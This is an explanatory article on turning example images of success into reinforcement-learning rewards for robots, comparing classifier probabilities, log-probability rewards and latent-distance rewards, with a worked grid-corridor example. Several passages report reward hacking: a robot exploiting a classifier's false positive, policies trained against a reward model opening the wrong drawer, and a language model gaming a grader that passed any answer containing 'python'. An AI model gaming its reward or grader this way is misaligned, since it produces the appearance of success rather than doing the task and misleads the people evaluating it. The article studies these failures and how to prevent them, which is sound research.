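# Success-classifier rewards and latent-distance rewards in reinforcement learning

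## How example images become a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. The rules of a board game determine the reward, but a robot at a kitchen table has no such rules, so the person who wants the job done has to supply it. That person may find it much easier to show what success looks like than to write a program that recognises it.

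Two methods turn pictures of success into a reward. One trains a classifier, a model that outputs the probability that the current camera image shows a success, and uses that probability, or something derived from it, as the reward. The other compresses images into short vectors and gives the agent more reward the closer the current image's vector is to that of a goal image. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) uses the classifier method on a real robot arm that fits memory modules and assembles parts for data centres, and *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance method on a set of benchmark manipulation tasks.

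### A mug and a coaster

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) set a robot arm the task of pushing a mug onto a coaster, both in simulation and on a real arm. The state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including the positions of the mug and coaster and the angle of every joint. The robot receives only an observation, which may leave out part of the state, such as the position of a mug hidden behind the gripper. On the real arm, the observation is a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, notes that the literature often writes s for both state and observation.

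An action here is a small movement of the gripper. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. For this robot, it is a neural network that takes the image as input and outputs the movement. An episode is one attempt at the task, which starts with the mug in a new position and ends at the cut-off.

After every action the agent receives a reward, and the return is the sum of these rewards over the episode. Learning means adjusting the policy until its expected return is as high as possible. Usually later rewards count for less. With a discount γ between 0 and 1, the return is

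r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first step. Singh and colleagues set γ to 0.99. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for that figure: a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 after a delay of 15 steps and about 0.84 after a delay of 17. So haste pays, though only a little, and a reward 500 steps away is worth less than a hundredth of its face value.

Rewarding success requires a way to detect it. In simulation, the mug's position is available, so Singh and colleagues could count a success whenever the mug ended within 3 cm of the goal. On a real table, that position isn't directly available. Engineers have measured success by pointing thermal cameras at poured liquids and attaching accelerometers to doors, but each new task requires new instruments. A person could judge every outcome instead, but even the short mug runs on the real arm took 6,200 steps,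 about 90 minutes, and other tasks take many times that. A person can more easily place the mug on the coaster by hand a number of times and photograph it. Singh and colleagues supplied 80 such images. The images show only the outcome, so the agent must find the movements that lead to it.

### Learning from differences in reward

An agent learns only from differences in reward that it has experienced. Suppose the reward is 1 when the mug stands on the coaster and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. If the mug never lands on the coaster in the first hundred episodes, every return is 0, and nothing in the data favours one movement over another. With this reward, exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know, has to produce one complete success by luck before the agent can begin to improve.

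A sparse reward is flat except near success, while a dense reward changes with almost every action. For example, the negative of the distance between the mug and the coaster is a dense reward. It rises when the agent pushes the mug closer to the coaster and falls when the agent pushes it away, so the agent can learn something from its first push.

Reward shaping means changing or adding to a reward to speed up learning, but it can teach an agent the wrong behavior. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that earns a small reward for each contact with the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

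### The classifier route

A success classifier, nowadays nearly always a neural network, learns from two kinds of example. The positives are the goal images and the negatives are images in which the task is not done. For each image the network computes an unbounded score x, the logit, and the sigmoid function

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

squashes it into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.95 and a logit of −3 gives 0.05.

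Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy, which is a penalty of −log p for every positive and −log(1 − p) for every negative, where p is the network's output. The penalty for a goal image is 0.11 if the output is 0.9 and 2.30 if the output is 0.1. It reaches zero only when the output is exactly 1 for a positive or exactly 0 for a negative. Training therefore keeps pushing the outputs for the two groups further apart long after it has separated them, which is one reason a trained classifier tends to output almost 0 for everything that is not close to a success.

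The most direct reward is the classifier's output, r(s) = p(s). Johannsmeier and Narang use a coarser reward of 1 when the output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

Goal images alone are not enough to train such a classifier, because a network trained only on positives could output 1 for every image without penalty. The training set also needs failures, and they must be varied, because the classifier's output for an image unlike any it was trained on can be almost anything. Singh and colleagues hold that a fixed set of negatives is safe only if it covers the entire state space, which is hard for a person to photograph. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning, describes how to avoid this by adding every state the agent visits to the training set as a failure and retraining the classifier as the policy changes. These examples are called policy negatives.

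### The distance route

An encoder is a network that compresses an observation into a short vector, and the space of these vectors is called the latent space. An 84-by-84 colour image consists of 21,168 numbers. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses, as a point of comparison, an encoder that ends in a layer of 50 units.

One common way to obtain an encoder is to train it together with a decoder, a second network that has to rebuild the image from the vector. The pair is an autoencoder. The decoder cannot restore what the vector has lost, so training favours vectors that record whatever accounts for most of the picture. This needs no labels. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, let the robot move at random, collect the images and train a probabilistic version of the autoencoder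 on them. They then encode the current image and the goal image g, and the reward is minus the distance between the two vectors:

r(s) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

where e is the encoder. This latent-distance reward is 0 where the two vectors coincide and negative everywhere else.

Comparing pixels directly, without an encoder, can give a poor measure of how far an object has moved. Suppose a camera looks down at the mug on a plain table. Once the mug has moved by more than its own width, the images before and after differ by the same amount whether it has travelled ten centimetres or fifty. An arm swinging across the view may also change more pixels than the mug does. Nair and colleagues reject pixel distance because two similar arrangements of the world can produce images that are extremely far apart.

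When there are several goal images, Protopapa and colleagues, whose encoder takes a graph of detected objects instead of raw pixels, average the vectors of the final frames of their demonstration videos and measure the distance to that average. Xie and colleagues measure the distance to each of five goal images and use the smallest. The choice matters when success can take more than one form. In another task from Singh and colleagues, the robot may put a book into any free slot on a shelf. The average of the vectors for "book in the left slot" and "book in the right slot" may well match neither outcome, whereas a classifier can give both a high probability.

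The same photographs produce two different quantities. The success probability estimates whether the task is done. The latent distance measures how much the scene differs, after compression, from one in which the task was done. For an agent that has to act to reach the goal, the distance that matters is the step distance, the number of actions it takes to get from one state to another, and neither quantity measures that.

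### The U-shaped corridor

A grid world small enough to work through by hand shows how much these quantities can differ. It has two arms separated by a wall and connected only by the cell (10,1). The lower arm runs from (0,0) to (10,0), and the upper arm runs from (0,2) to (10,2). Each action moves the agent to a free neighbouring cell. The agent starts at S, (5,0). The goal G, at (0,2), is near S in a straight line but on the other side of the wall. D marks the dead end.

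```
y=2   G . . . . . . . . . .
y=1   # # # # # # # # # # .
y=0   D . . . . S . . . . .
```

Farama Foundation's *Point Maze*, a standard test environment in which the agent pushes a ball, includes a U-shaped maze with arms three cells long. It offers a sparse reward (1 within half a metre of the goal, otherwise 0) or a dense one (the exponential of the negative straight-line distance to the goal). *To the Max* (2024) compares rewards of both types with one based on the true shortest path through the maze.

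| Cell | Position | Straight-line distance to goal | Steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,0) | start | 5.39 | 17 |
| (4,0) | one step left of start | 4.47 | 18 |
| (6,0) | one step right of start | 6.32 | 16 |
| (0,0) | dead end | 2.00 | 22 |
| (10,0) | lower corner | 10.20 | 12 |
| (10,1) | link | 10.05 | 11 |
| (0,2) | goal | 0 | 0 |

The straight-line column stands in for the latent distance. An encoder that recovered the agent's position perfectly would map each cell to its coordinates, so the distance between two latent vectors would be the straight-line distance between their cells. This is about the best one could hope for from an encoder trained to reconstruct images, but it ignores the wall. A step left from the start brings the agent closer to the goal in a straight line but increases the number of steps needed to reach it. The dead end is more steps from the goal than any other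 cell in the corridor, yet it is closer in a straight line than every other cell in the lower arm.

The agent receives a reward for the state it reaches after each step, but none for the state it starts in. The first reward is for (4,0) or (6,0), and an agent on the shortest route receives the reward for the goal cell on its seventeenth step. When γ is 0.99, the first reward has a weight of 1 and the seventeenth has a weight of 0.99^16, or about 0.85.

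In the corridor, an agent that picks at random among the free neighbouring cells, with no step limit, takes 459 steps on average to first reach the goal, 27 times the length of the shortest route. If only the goal cell gives a reward, the agent has nothing to learn from until then. The corridor has just 23 cells and at most two possible moves from each, and a robot arm has many more possible moves.

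### Speed and faithfulness

We can evaluate any such reward by how fast a policy learns from it and whether that policy does the task.

The second of these depends in part on whether the reward is faithful, meaning that the policies with the highest return under it are the ones that succeed at the intended task. Faithfulness is a property of the reward alone, so a faithful reward can still be hard to learn from. For example, with a discount below 1, a reward of 1 at the goal cell and 0 elsewhere is faithful in the corridor, since no policy that stays away from the goal can match the return of one that reaches it, but an agent learns slowly from this reward for the reason just given.

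An agent can also learn readily from a reward that leads it to the wrong behavior. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier's output as its reward. The robot found an unusual arm position, unlike any of the negatives in the training set, for which the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 even though the object was not on the marker.

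A policy can fail even when its reward is faithful. Learning proceeds by small changes, so it may stop at a local optimum, a behaviour that every small change makes worse under the reward although a better one exists. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) is about this problem with distance rewards in mazes. An unfaithful reward can produce the same symptom, an agent that settles somewhere other than the goal. One can test which it is by taking a policy that succeeds, written by hand if necessary, and computing its return under the same reward. If it scores higher than the learned policy, the agent is stuck in a local optimum, and better exploration may help. If it scores lower, the reward is at fault, and more training will only reinforce the wrong behaviour.

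## Success probability used directly as the reward

A policy earns a high return under r(s) = p(s) by reaching states that the success classifier scores close to 1 and staying there. This is the intended behaviour as long as the scores are right. But a new agent has difficulty reaching those states, because the scores far from a success are all so close to 0 that it cannot tell a useful step from a useless one.

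### Why the score goes flat

Once the classifier gives every goal image a positive logit and every failure a negative one, doubling all the logits lowers the cross-entropy loss on every example. This is true however large the logits already are, so no finite logits minimize the loss.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyzes linear classifiers, whose logit is a weighted sum of their inputs. When a linear boundary can separate the groups, training moves the boundary very slowly toward the position with the widest margin on either side, while the weights grow without limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also describes this growth. The 2017 proof covers deep networks only in a restricted setting, but the scaling argument applies to any network whose last layer is a weighted sum, because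 doubling that layer's weights doubles the logit.

Suppose the classifier's logit in the U-shaped corridor is k(1 − d), where d is the straight-line distance to the goal in cells and k grows during training. The decision boundary stays one cell from the goal, but the success probability changes more steeply across it as k grows.

| Cell | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,0), start | 0.012 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
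| (4,0), one step left | 0.030 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| (6,0), one step right | 0.005 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| (0,0), dead end | 0.27 | 0.047 | 0.0025 |
| (1,2), beside the goal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0,2), goal | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.9975 |

By k = 6 the score is nearly 1 at the goal, one half beside it and almost 0 everywhere else. This flattening is called saturation. Stopping the training early would keep a visible slope, but in this corridor the slope leads left from the start, into the dead end. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates that mazes can show both faults.

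Singh and colleagues liken a classifier with a hard boundary to a sparse reward, and they soften the boundary with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. A mixture of 70% goal image and 30% failure image, for example, gets the label 0.7. They found that this made the reward smoother and easier to learn from. But a blended image overlays two photographs rather than showing a mug 70% of the way to its coaster, so the smoother reward is not guaranteed to rise along the route the robot has to take.

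Researchers had already encountered saturation in image generation. In a generative adversarial network, a generator makes images and a discriminator outputs the probability that an image is real. The generator learns from the slope of that probability, which shows how a small change to the image would alter it. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proved that if real and generated images occupy separate regions, there is a perfect discriminator that outputs 1 throughout the real region and 0 throughout the generated one, so its slope is zero at every image in either region. Under the original training objective, the generator's learning signal shrinks towards zero as the discriminator approaches perfection.

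A discriminator can become perfectly accurate with little training. Arjovsky and Bottou froze a generator and trained a new discriminator against it, and the discriminator's accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even when the generated images were already remarkably good. If a success classifier replaces the discriminator and a policy replaces the generator, the agent is slightly better off than the generator. It doesn't need the classifier's output to have a slope at its current state, because it can receive a reward of nearly 1 by succeeding once by chance.

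### A faithful reward with nothing to follow

With k = 6, the classifier's logit is 6 − 6d. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps with no discount, and the agent can stay where it is. On the shortest route, it reaches the goal at step 17 and can stay there until the episode ends. It then collects 34 rewards of 0.9975, plus about 0.5 from the cell before the goal, for a total of 34.4. An agent that walks left reaches the dead end at step 5 and collects 46 rewards of 0.0025, or about 0.11. The agent that goes to the goal collects about 300 times as much, and no other behaviour yields more, so the reward is faithful.

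At the start, the agent's choice of step barely changes its reward. A step left raises the reward by 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a step right lowers it by 4 × 10⁻¹². The return is a sum of these raw scores, and the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds 1.0000000009 to 1, so a difference this small is lost in a return near 1. Taking the logarithm of each score would make the difference sizeable, because the score on the left is almost 70,000 times the score on the right.

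Luck accounts for the rest. An agent that moves to a random neighbouring cell at every step reaches the goal in about one in 65 episodes of 50 steps.

The raw score also rewards the agent for waiting next to the goal if the episode ends as soon as the agent enters it. The classifier gives (1,2) a score of 0.5 because it is uncertain, and the agent receives that score as reward on every step it stays there. Going straight in earns only 1.5 (0.5 for (1,2) and 1 for the goal), while waiting on (1,2) and entering at the fiftieth step earns 18. With no step limit and a discount of 0.99, the agent does best never to enter.

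### Making the reward binary

The 0.85 cut-off that Johannsmeier and Narang use for their robot arm removes the reward for waiting near the goal. In the corridor, only the goal cell's success probability passes the cut-off, so waiting on (1,2) gives no reward. With a discount below 1, the best policy is then the shortest route to the goal, whether or not the episode ends there. The cut-off also removes the gradual rise in reward close to the goal, but an agent that can use that rise is only a step or two away.

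A thresholded reward is deliberately sparse. The approach goes back to HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms with a person standing by, which Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They decided against reward shaping because it takes a long time to design, has to be redone for every task, and isn't feasible for some complex tasks. Instead, they give a reward of 1 when a classifier detects success and 0 otherwise.

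The discount then encourages speed. The robot chooses ten actions per second, and γ is 0.97 for inserting a memory module. The trained policy takes 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 8.3 for a policy trained to imitate people. Succeeding 3.5 seconds earlier multiplies the discounted reward by 2.9.

### What takes the place of shaping

For each task, an operator steers the arm by hand and presses a button whenever the task is complete to label the camera images. About 200 positive and 1,000 negative images, which take about five minutes to collect, usually produce a classifier that is right on more than 95% of test images. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and training begins.

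The resulting policies succeeded in 100 trials out of 100 on each of twelve tasks, from plugging in a USB cable to using two arms to mount a car dashboard. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours per task, except for fitting a timing belt, which took 6 hours. In one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, a person rather than a classifier judged the outcome of each episode.

These results do not show that a binary reward is easy to learn from. Luo and colleagues also trained policies with parts of the human help removed, with the following success rates:

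| Task | No demonstrations or corrections | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory module insertion | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Dashboard assembly | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Without help, the robot learned nothing on any of the three.

A second network estimates the return that will follow each action in each state. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. A demonstration helps because it adds a success to the data. Training then raises the estimate for the state just before the success, then for the one before that, and so on back to the start.

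In the corridor, with γ at 0.97 and an episode that ends at the goal, the value estimates after training would be 0.614 for the start, 0.633 for the cell to its right and 0.596 for the cell to its left. The estimates rise toward the goal, and the differences between them are about twenty million times larger than those in the raw score. The reward is still flat, but the agent can now follow these estimates, which the learner has built from successes. HIL-SERL draws half of every training batch from the demonstrations to keep those successes in the training data.

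The operator watches the robot, takes over to correct it when it gets stuck or is about to fail, and then hands back control. The system adds the operator's actions to the demonstrations. Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that carry the arm all the way to success, because early in training these make the value estimates too high and learning unstable. As the policy improves, the operator intervenes less often, and by the end not at all.

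Starting close to the goal also helps. For the memory module, the robot starts with the module already in its gripper, from a pose that varies by 4 cm in two directions and by 6 degrees, and an episode lasts at most ten seconds. In the corridor, an agent that moves at random from (5,2), five steps from the goal, reaches it in nearly half of all 50-step episodes, compared with one in 65 from the usual start. The resulting skill is narrower, however. Luo and colleagues randomised little, did not test their policies in unstructured surroundings, and left open whether the method extends to much longer tasks.

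Two years later, PAKT kept this approach but changed how people guide the arm and how the arm carries out commands. Johannsmeier and Narang compared it with their own run of HIL-SERL on inserting a peg, a memory module, a fixture and a busbar (a metal bar that carries current). Both systems succeeded in 100% of peg trials and 99% of fixture trials, but PAKT succeeded in 98% of memory-module trials and 99% of busbar trials, compared with 88% and 85% for HIL-SERL. The memory-module figures are averages over five training runs, and the others come from single runs. Both systems use the same binary reward, so the reward can't explain the gap, which nearly vanished when HIL-SERL's hand controller was paired with PAKT's way of moving the arm.

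Johannsmeier and Narang report how much human effort training took, not how many hours. The 20 demonstrations for each task took between 146 and 183 seconds, and the cumulative number of interventions was 62% to 86% lower than with HIL-SERL. They capped training at one million network updates.

Twenty demonstrations followed by live corrections remain a common starting point, as in *ReF-HIL* (2026), which covers five tasks on another make of arm. Training can also start from a policy already learned by imitation. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains such policies inside a learned video model that predicts camera images, and starts some of the imagined attempts near the moments where the current policy tends to fail. A binary success reward worked about as well as a dense reward from a large vision-language model and was much faster to compute. The weaker starting policy already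 succeeded in 40.5% of attempts, so the reward varied from the first batch on, and training raised the success rate to 69.5%.

### Classifier exploitation

Using success probability as the reward assumes that a high score means success. This assumption is especially likely to fail in reinforcement learning, which searches for the states that score highest, including those where the classifier is wrong. In classifier exploitation, the policy reaches states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes, such as the odd arm position that scored 1.0 in Singh's experiment. High test accuracy provides limited assurance against this because the test images come from an operator's movements rather than the policy's. Even a classifier that is 97% accurate has many chances to make a mistake, since it judges up to 100 images in a ten-second attempt.

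A threshold stops the agent from collecting reward in failed states that the classifier scores only moderately high. Without one, an agent that spends 50 steps in a failed state with a score of 0.6 collects a total reward of 30, which is more than it gets for succeeding at step 40. With a threshold of 0.85, it collects nothing in that state. A threshold does not help when the classifier gives a failed state a score above it.

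Training on a success probability can make one kind of failure more common even as the success rate rises, so the problem can go unnoticed. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the HIL-SERL group) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward was the success probability from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores video frames against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they trained on the simulator's own record of the task instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. On a real arm, policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training.

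Most failed attempts barely move anything and score low, so opening any drawer earns a higher reward. Training therefore turns some of these failures into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures, even if Robometer doesn't score the wrong drawer above the right one. A threshold would have made little difference. Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode when the success probability passes 0.6, and in the drawer task 89% of the wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with only 73% of the successes.

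Binary rewards for language models fail in a similar way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty automatic graders, finds that a systematic error does damage only if the policy can reach its trigger. Training with a grader that wrongly passed any answer containing the word "python" cut the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%, but the policy did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time. This suggests another benefit of HIL-SERL's short episodes and watchful operator, since a robot that stays within a few centimetres of a slot can reach fewer strange states.

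The more direct remedy is to train the classifier on near misses. Johannsmeier and Narang use about 3,000 negative examples per task and deliberately include cases such as a module that is half inserted or touches the wrong slot. This works for mistakes that a person can foresee.

When the agent finds a state with an undeserved high score, retraining the classifier with policy negatives lowers that score, and the agent has to look elsewhere. Singh and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without policy negatives on a real robot arm, using the logarithm of the score as the reward. With a classifier trained once on a fixed set of examples, the arm never succeeded at pushing a mug, draping a cloth over a box or shelving a book. With policy negatives, the success rates were 0%, 100% and 60%, respectively.

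### When real successes become negatives

The weakness of policy negatives is that nobody checks them, and once the policy improves, some of them are successes.

A formula from the work on image generation shows the effect. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best possible classifier outputs

p(s) = P₊(s) / (P₊(s) + P₋(s))

where P₊(s) is the share of the positives that show state s and P₋(s) is the share of the negatives that do. Arjovsky and Bottou give it for real and generated images. In the corridor, all the positives show the goal cell, so P₊ is 1 there. If the agent has never reached the goal, P₋ is 0 and the score is 1. If the negatives come from an agent that spends 34 of its 50 steps at the goal, P₋ is 0.68 and the score is 0.6. An agent that did nothing but succeed would bring it down to 0.5.

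This does limited harm in the corridor when the reward is the raw score, because the goal still scores 0.5 and every other cell scores 0. With a cut-off at 0.85, the agent gets no reward for doing the task once the goal cell makes up more than 18% of the negatives (nine steps out of 50), because the goal's score then falls below the cut-off.

Using success probability as the reward causes problems in tasks with several forms of success, even without a cut-off. Suppose half of the goal images show the book in the left slot and half in the right, and all the negatives show the book after the agent has put it in the right slot. The score for the right slot falls to 0.5/1.5, or one third, while the left slot, which the agent has not tried, still scores 1. The reward therefore favours moving a correctly placed book from the right slot to the left.

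Singh and colleagues draw their negatives from everything the robot has done since training began, so early failures dilute the later successes among them. At regular intervals, an operator also judges whether the highest-scoring image since the last query shows a success. If it does, the image joins the positives. The highest-scoring states are where a false positive would do the most harm and where a real success is most likely to be among the negatives. With 25 to 75 queries per training run, the success rate rose to 100% on all three tasks.

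HIL-SERL and PAKT avoid the problem by having a person label the negatives before training starts, and PAKT then freezes the classifier. A frozen classifier cannot start scoring a policy's successes as failures once the policy has learned the task, but it also cannot be corrected if the policy later finds a false positive. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) finds the same trade-off across about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. When verdicts are easier to produce and more frequent, a high score is weaker evidence of success at the task.

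## The logarithm of the success probability as the reward

At the start of the U-shaped corridor, a step left raises the success classifier's raw score, p(s), by less than a billionth. The reward r(s) = log p(s) makes that increase large enough to notice, because logarithms turn ratios into differences. If the classifier scores one state a thousand times higher than another, the first state's reward is 6.9 higher, however small both scores are. The reward is 0 when success is certain and negative otherwise.

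### Success as an event

The logarithm also has a theoretical justification. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that treats choosing actions as inferring which actions an agent probably took, given that it succeeded. This approach is called control as inference.

For each step t there is an event variable eₜ, which is 1 if the state reached at that step is a success and 0 if it is not. The classifier's output p(sₜ) estimates the probability that eₜ is 1. Suppose success has to hold at every step of an episode. The probability that a path through the states s₁ to s_T meets this condition is the product

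p(s₁) · p(s₂) · … · p(s_T)

and the logarithm of the product is log p(s₁) + log p(s₂) + … + log p(s_T). This sum is the undiscounted return under the log-probability reward.

Suppose an agent picks its actions at random, and we keep only the attempts in which success held at every step. If every action has a certain result and every state offers the same number of actions, all paths of a given length are equally likely before this selection. Among the attempts we keep, a path's frequency is proportional to e raised to its return, so a path with a return higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as common. A policy that reproduces these frequencies takes high-return paths more often but remains somewhat random.

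Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning aims for such a policy by maximising the sum of r(sₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The second term is a bonus for unpredictable actions. Singh and colleagues trained their robots with this kind of algorithm.

### At every step, or at least once

Fu and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, that success happen at least once before the episode ends. To compare the two, let V(s) be the logarithm of the probability that the undirected agent meets the condition in the steps that remain from state s. Let Q(s,a) be the same quantity when its next action is a. The action leads to a next state s′, and E is the average over the states it may lead to. For success at every step,

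Q(s,a) = log E[p(s′) · e^V(s′)]

and for success at least once,

Q(s,a) = log E[p(s′) + (1 − p(s′)) · e^V(s′)]

In both cases, V(s) is the logarithm of the average of e^Q(s,a) over the actions. These rules are backups, which carry values from the end of an episode back to its start. The first rule requires the next state and all later states to be successes, while the second requires at least one of them to be.

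If the action's result is certain, the first rule simplifies to Q(s,a) = log p(s′) + V(s′), the reward for the next state plus that state's value. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm therefore needs only log p as its reward. If the result is uncertain, the exact rule lets the agent assume good luck, so practical learners instead average log p(s′) + V(s′) over the possible next states. The second rule does not split into a reward and a value, but it is one way to derive rewards that estimate the number of steps remaining.

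The two conditions can lead to different behaviour. A product of probabilities is small if any one of them is small, so the every-step condition favours a steady, mediocre success probability over an uneven one. An agent that always stays in states with p = 0.5 receives a reward of −0.69 per step. An agent that alternates between p = 1 and p = 0.1 receives −1.15 per step on average, although its average success probability is higher.

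Fu and colleagues found such a difference when a simulated robot arm threw a block at a target. Under the every-step condition, the arm made a short toss that kept the block fairly near the target throughout. The block's average distance from the target was 0.59, and its smallest distance was 0.36. Under the at-least-once condition, the average distance was about the same, at 0.61, but the block came within 0.25 of the target.

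### Three rewards from one classifier

Researchers have built three logarithmic rewards from the success probability. They differ in range and in how much they change when the classifier's logit rises slightly.

| Reward | Range | Change per unit of logit |
|---|---|---|
| log p | −∞ to 0 | 1 − p |
| logit, log p − log(1 − p) | −∞ to ∞ | 1 |
| −log(1 − p) | 0 to ∞ | p |

When p is close to 0, far from success, log p nearly equals the logit, while −log(1 − p) nearly equals p and is just as flat. When p is close to 1, log p levels off at 0 while −log(1 − p) keeps rising. The logit is the sum of log p and −log(1 − p), and it has no flat part.

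In the corridor, with the steepest classifier of the previous section (a logit of 6 − 6d, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal), the values are:

| Cell | p | log p | Logit | −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,0), start | 4 × 10⁻¹² | −26.3 | −26.3 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| (4,0), one step left | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −20.8 | −20.8 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| (6,0), one step right | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −31.9 | −31.9 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
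| (0,0), dead end | 0.0025 | −6.0 | −6.0 | 0.0025 |
| (1,2), beside the goal | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| (0,2), goal | 0.9975 | −0.0025 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The literature on VICE does not always keep these forms apart. In NeurIPS's reviews of *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), one reviewer objected that the theorem uses log p as the reward while the algorithm uses the logit. The form of the classifier, which Singh and colleagues write out, goes some way towards closing the gap. It outputs

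D(s,a) = e^f(s,a) / (e^f(s,a) + π(a|s))

where f is a neural network and π is the current policy. The logit of D is f(s,a) − log π(a|s), and training drives f towards log p. So the logit of D is the log-probability reward plus the maximum-entropy bonus. Singh and colleagues give the agent f as its reward and leave the bonus to the learner.

The logit of a plain classifier, whose formula does not include the policy, has a different meaning. *Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) describes a simplified VICE that uses this logit as its reward. For the best possible classifier, the logit is log P₊(s) − log P₋(s), where P₊(s) and P₋(s) are again the shares of the positives and the negatives that show state s. The reward is therefore high for states that are common among the goal images and rare in the agent's experience.

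*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) directly compares forms of the reward in language models. It trains a small model to write answers that a stronger model, used as a frozen judge, mistakes for its own. Here p is the probability the judge assigns to having written the answer itself. A pilot on school mathematics and programming tested four rewards computed from p. Accuracy on new questions rose by an average of 13.3 percentage points with log p, 9.3 with the logit, 9.0 with p and 7.3 with a yes-or-no verdict. Each figure comes from a single training run per subject and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead of log p is suggestive and the order of the other three could be due to chance.

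The sign of the reward cannot explain this result. The learner compares four answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so only the relative spacing of the rewards matters. If the four answers have p equal to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9, the rescaled rewards of the two worst differ by 0.02 when the reward is p and by 0.91 when it is log p, so the logarithm helps the learner distinguish between bad answers.

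Other recent work uses log-probabilities from large pretrained models. *TOPReward* (2026) measures whether a robot has finished its task by the log-probability that a video-and-text model gives to the word "True". To detect success, it subtracts the log-probability of "False". The difference is much like a logit, but requires no classifier training. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards a language model's reasoning by the log-probability of the known correct answer. That reward is a sum over the answer's words or word fragments, so longer answers produce larger penalties, just as longer journeys do under VICE's every-step condition. One variant divides the sum by the answer's length to remove this effect.

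### The slope returns with its errors

With log p as the reward, a step left from the start of the corridor gains 5.5 and a step right loses 5.6. The agent can learn from its first move, but it learns to walk left into the dead end.

In an undiscounted episode of 50 steps, an agent that walks to the dead end and stays there has a return of −331. An agent that takes the shortest route to the goal and stays there has a return of −543, because it crosses the far end of the corridor, where the reward is about −55 per step. The reward at the dead end is −6 per step, so the goal has the higher return only in episodes of 86 steps or more. With the raw score from the same classifier, the goal had 300 times the return of the dead end after 50 steps. Taking the logarithm gives the reward a steep slope to follow, which the raw score lacked, but makes the dead end the better choice in episodes of that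 length.

The logit gives a reward of 6 per step at the goal, which makes up for the long journey sooner. Staying in the dead end still gives a return 7 points higher over 50 steps, but going to the goal gives the higher return from 51 steps on. The discount factor also affects which return is higher. Under log p with no step limit and γ at 0.99, the return is −513 for going to the goal and −631 for staying in the dead end. With γ at 0.97, the value that HIL-SERL used for inserting a memory module, the dead end has the higher return, at −230 compared with −458 for the goal. Even when the goal has the higher return, an agent in the dead end has to accept lower rewards for many steps before it can discover this.

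The journey counts so heavily because the every-step condition requires success at all 50 steps, including the first 16, when the agent cannot be at the goal. The at-least-once condition does not penalize the journey. By the classifier's estimates, an agent that goes to the goal is nearly certain to succeed at least once, while an agent that waits in the dead end does so with a probability of 0.11. This makes the goal the better choice over 50 steps, but an agent that has not yet found the goal still estimates that its chances are best on the left. The calculation also treats each step in the dead end as an independent chance of success, so the estimate rises to 0.92 after 1,000 steps there, although nothing has changed.

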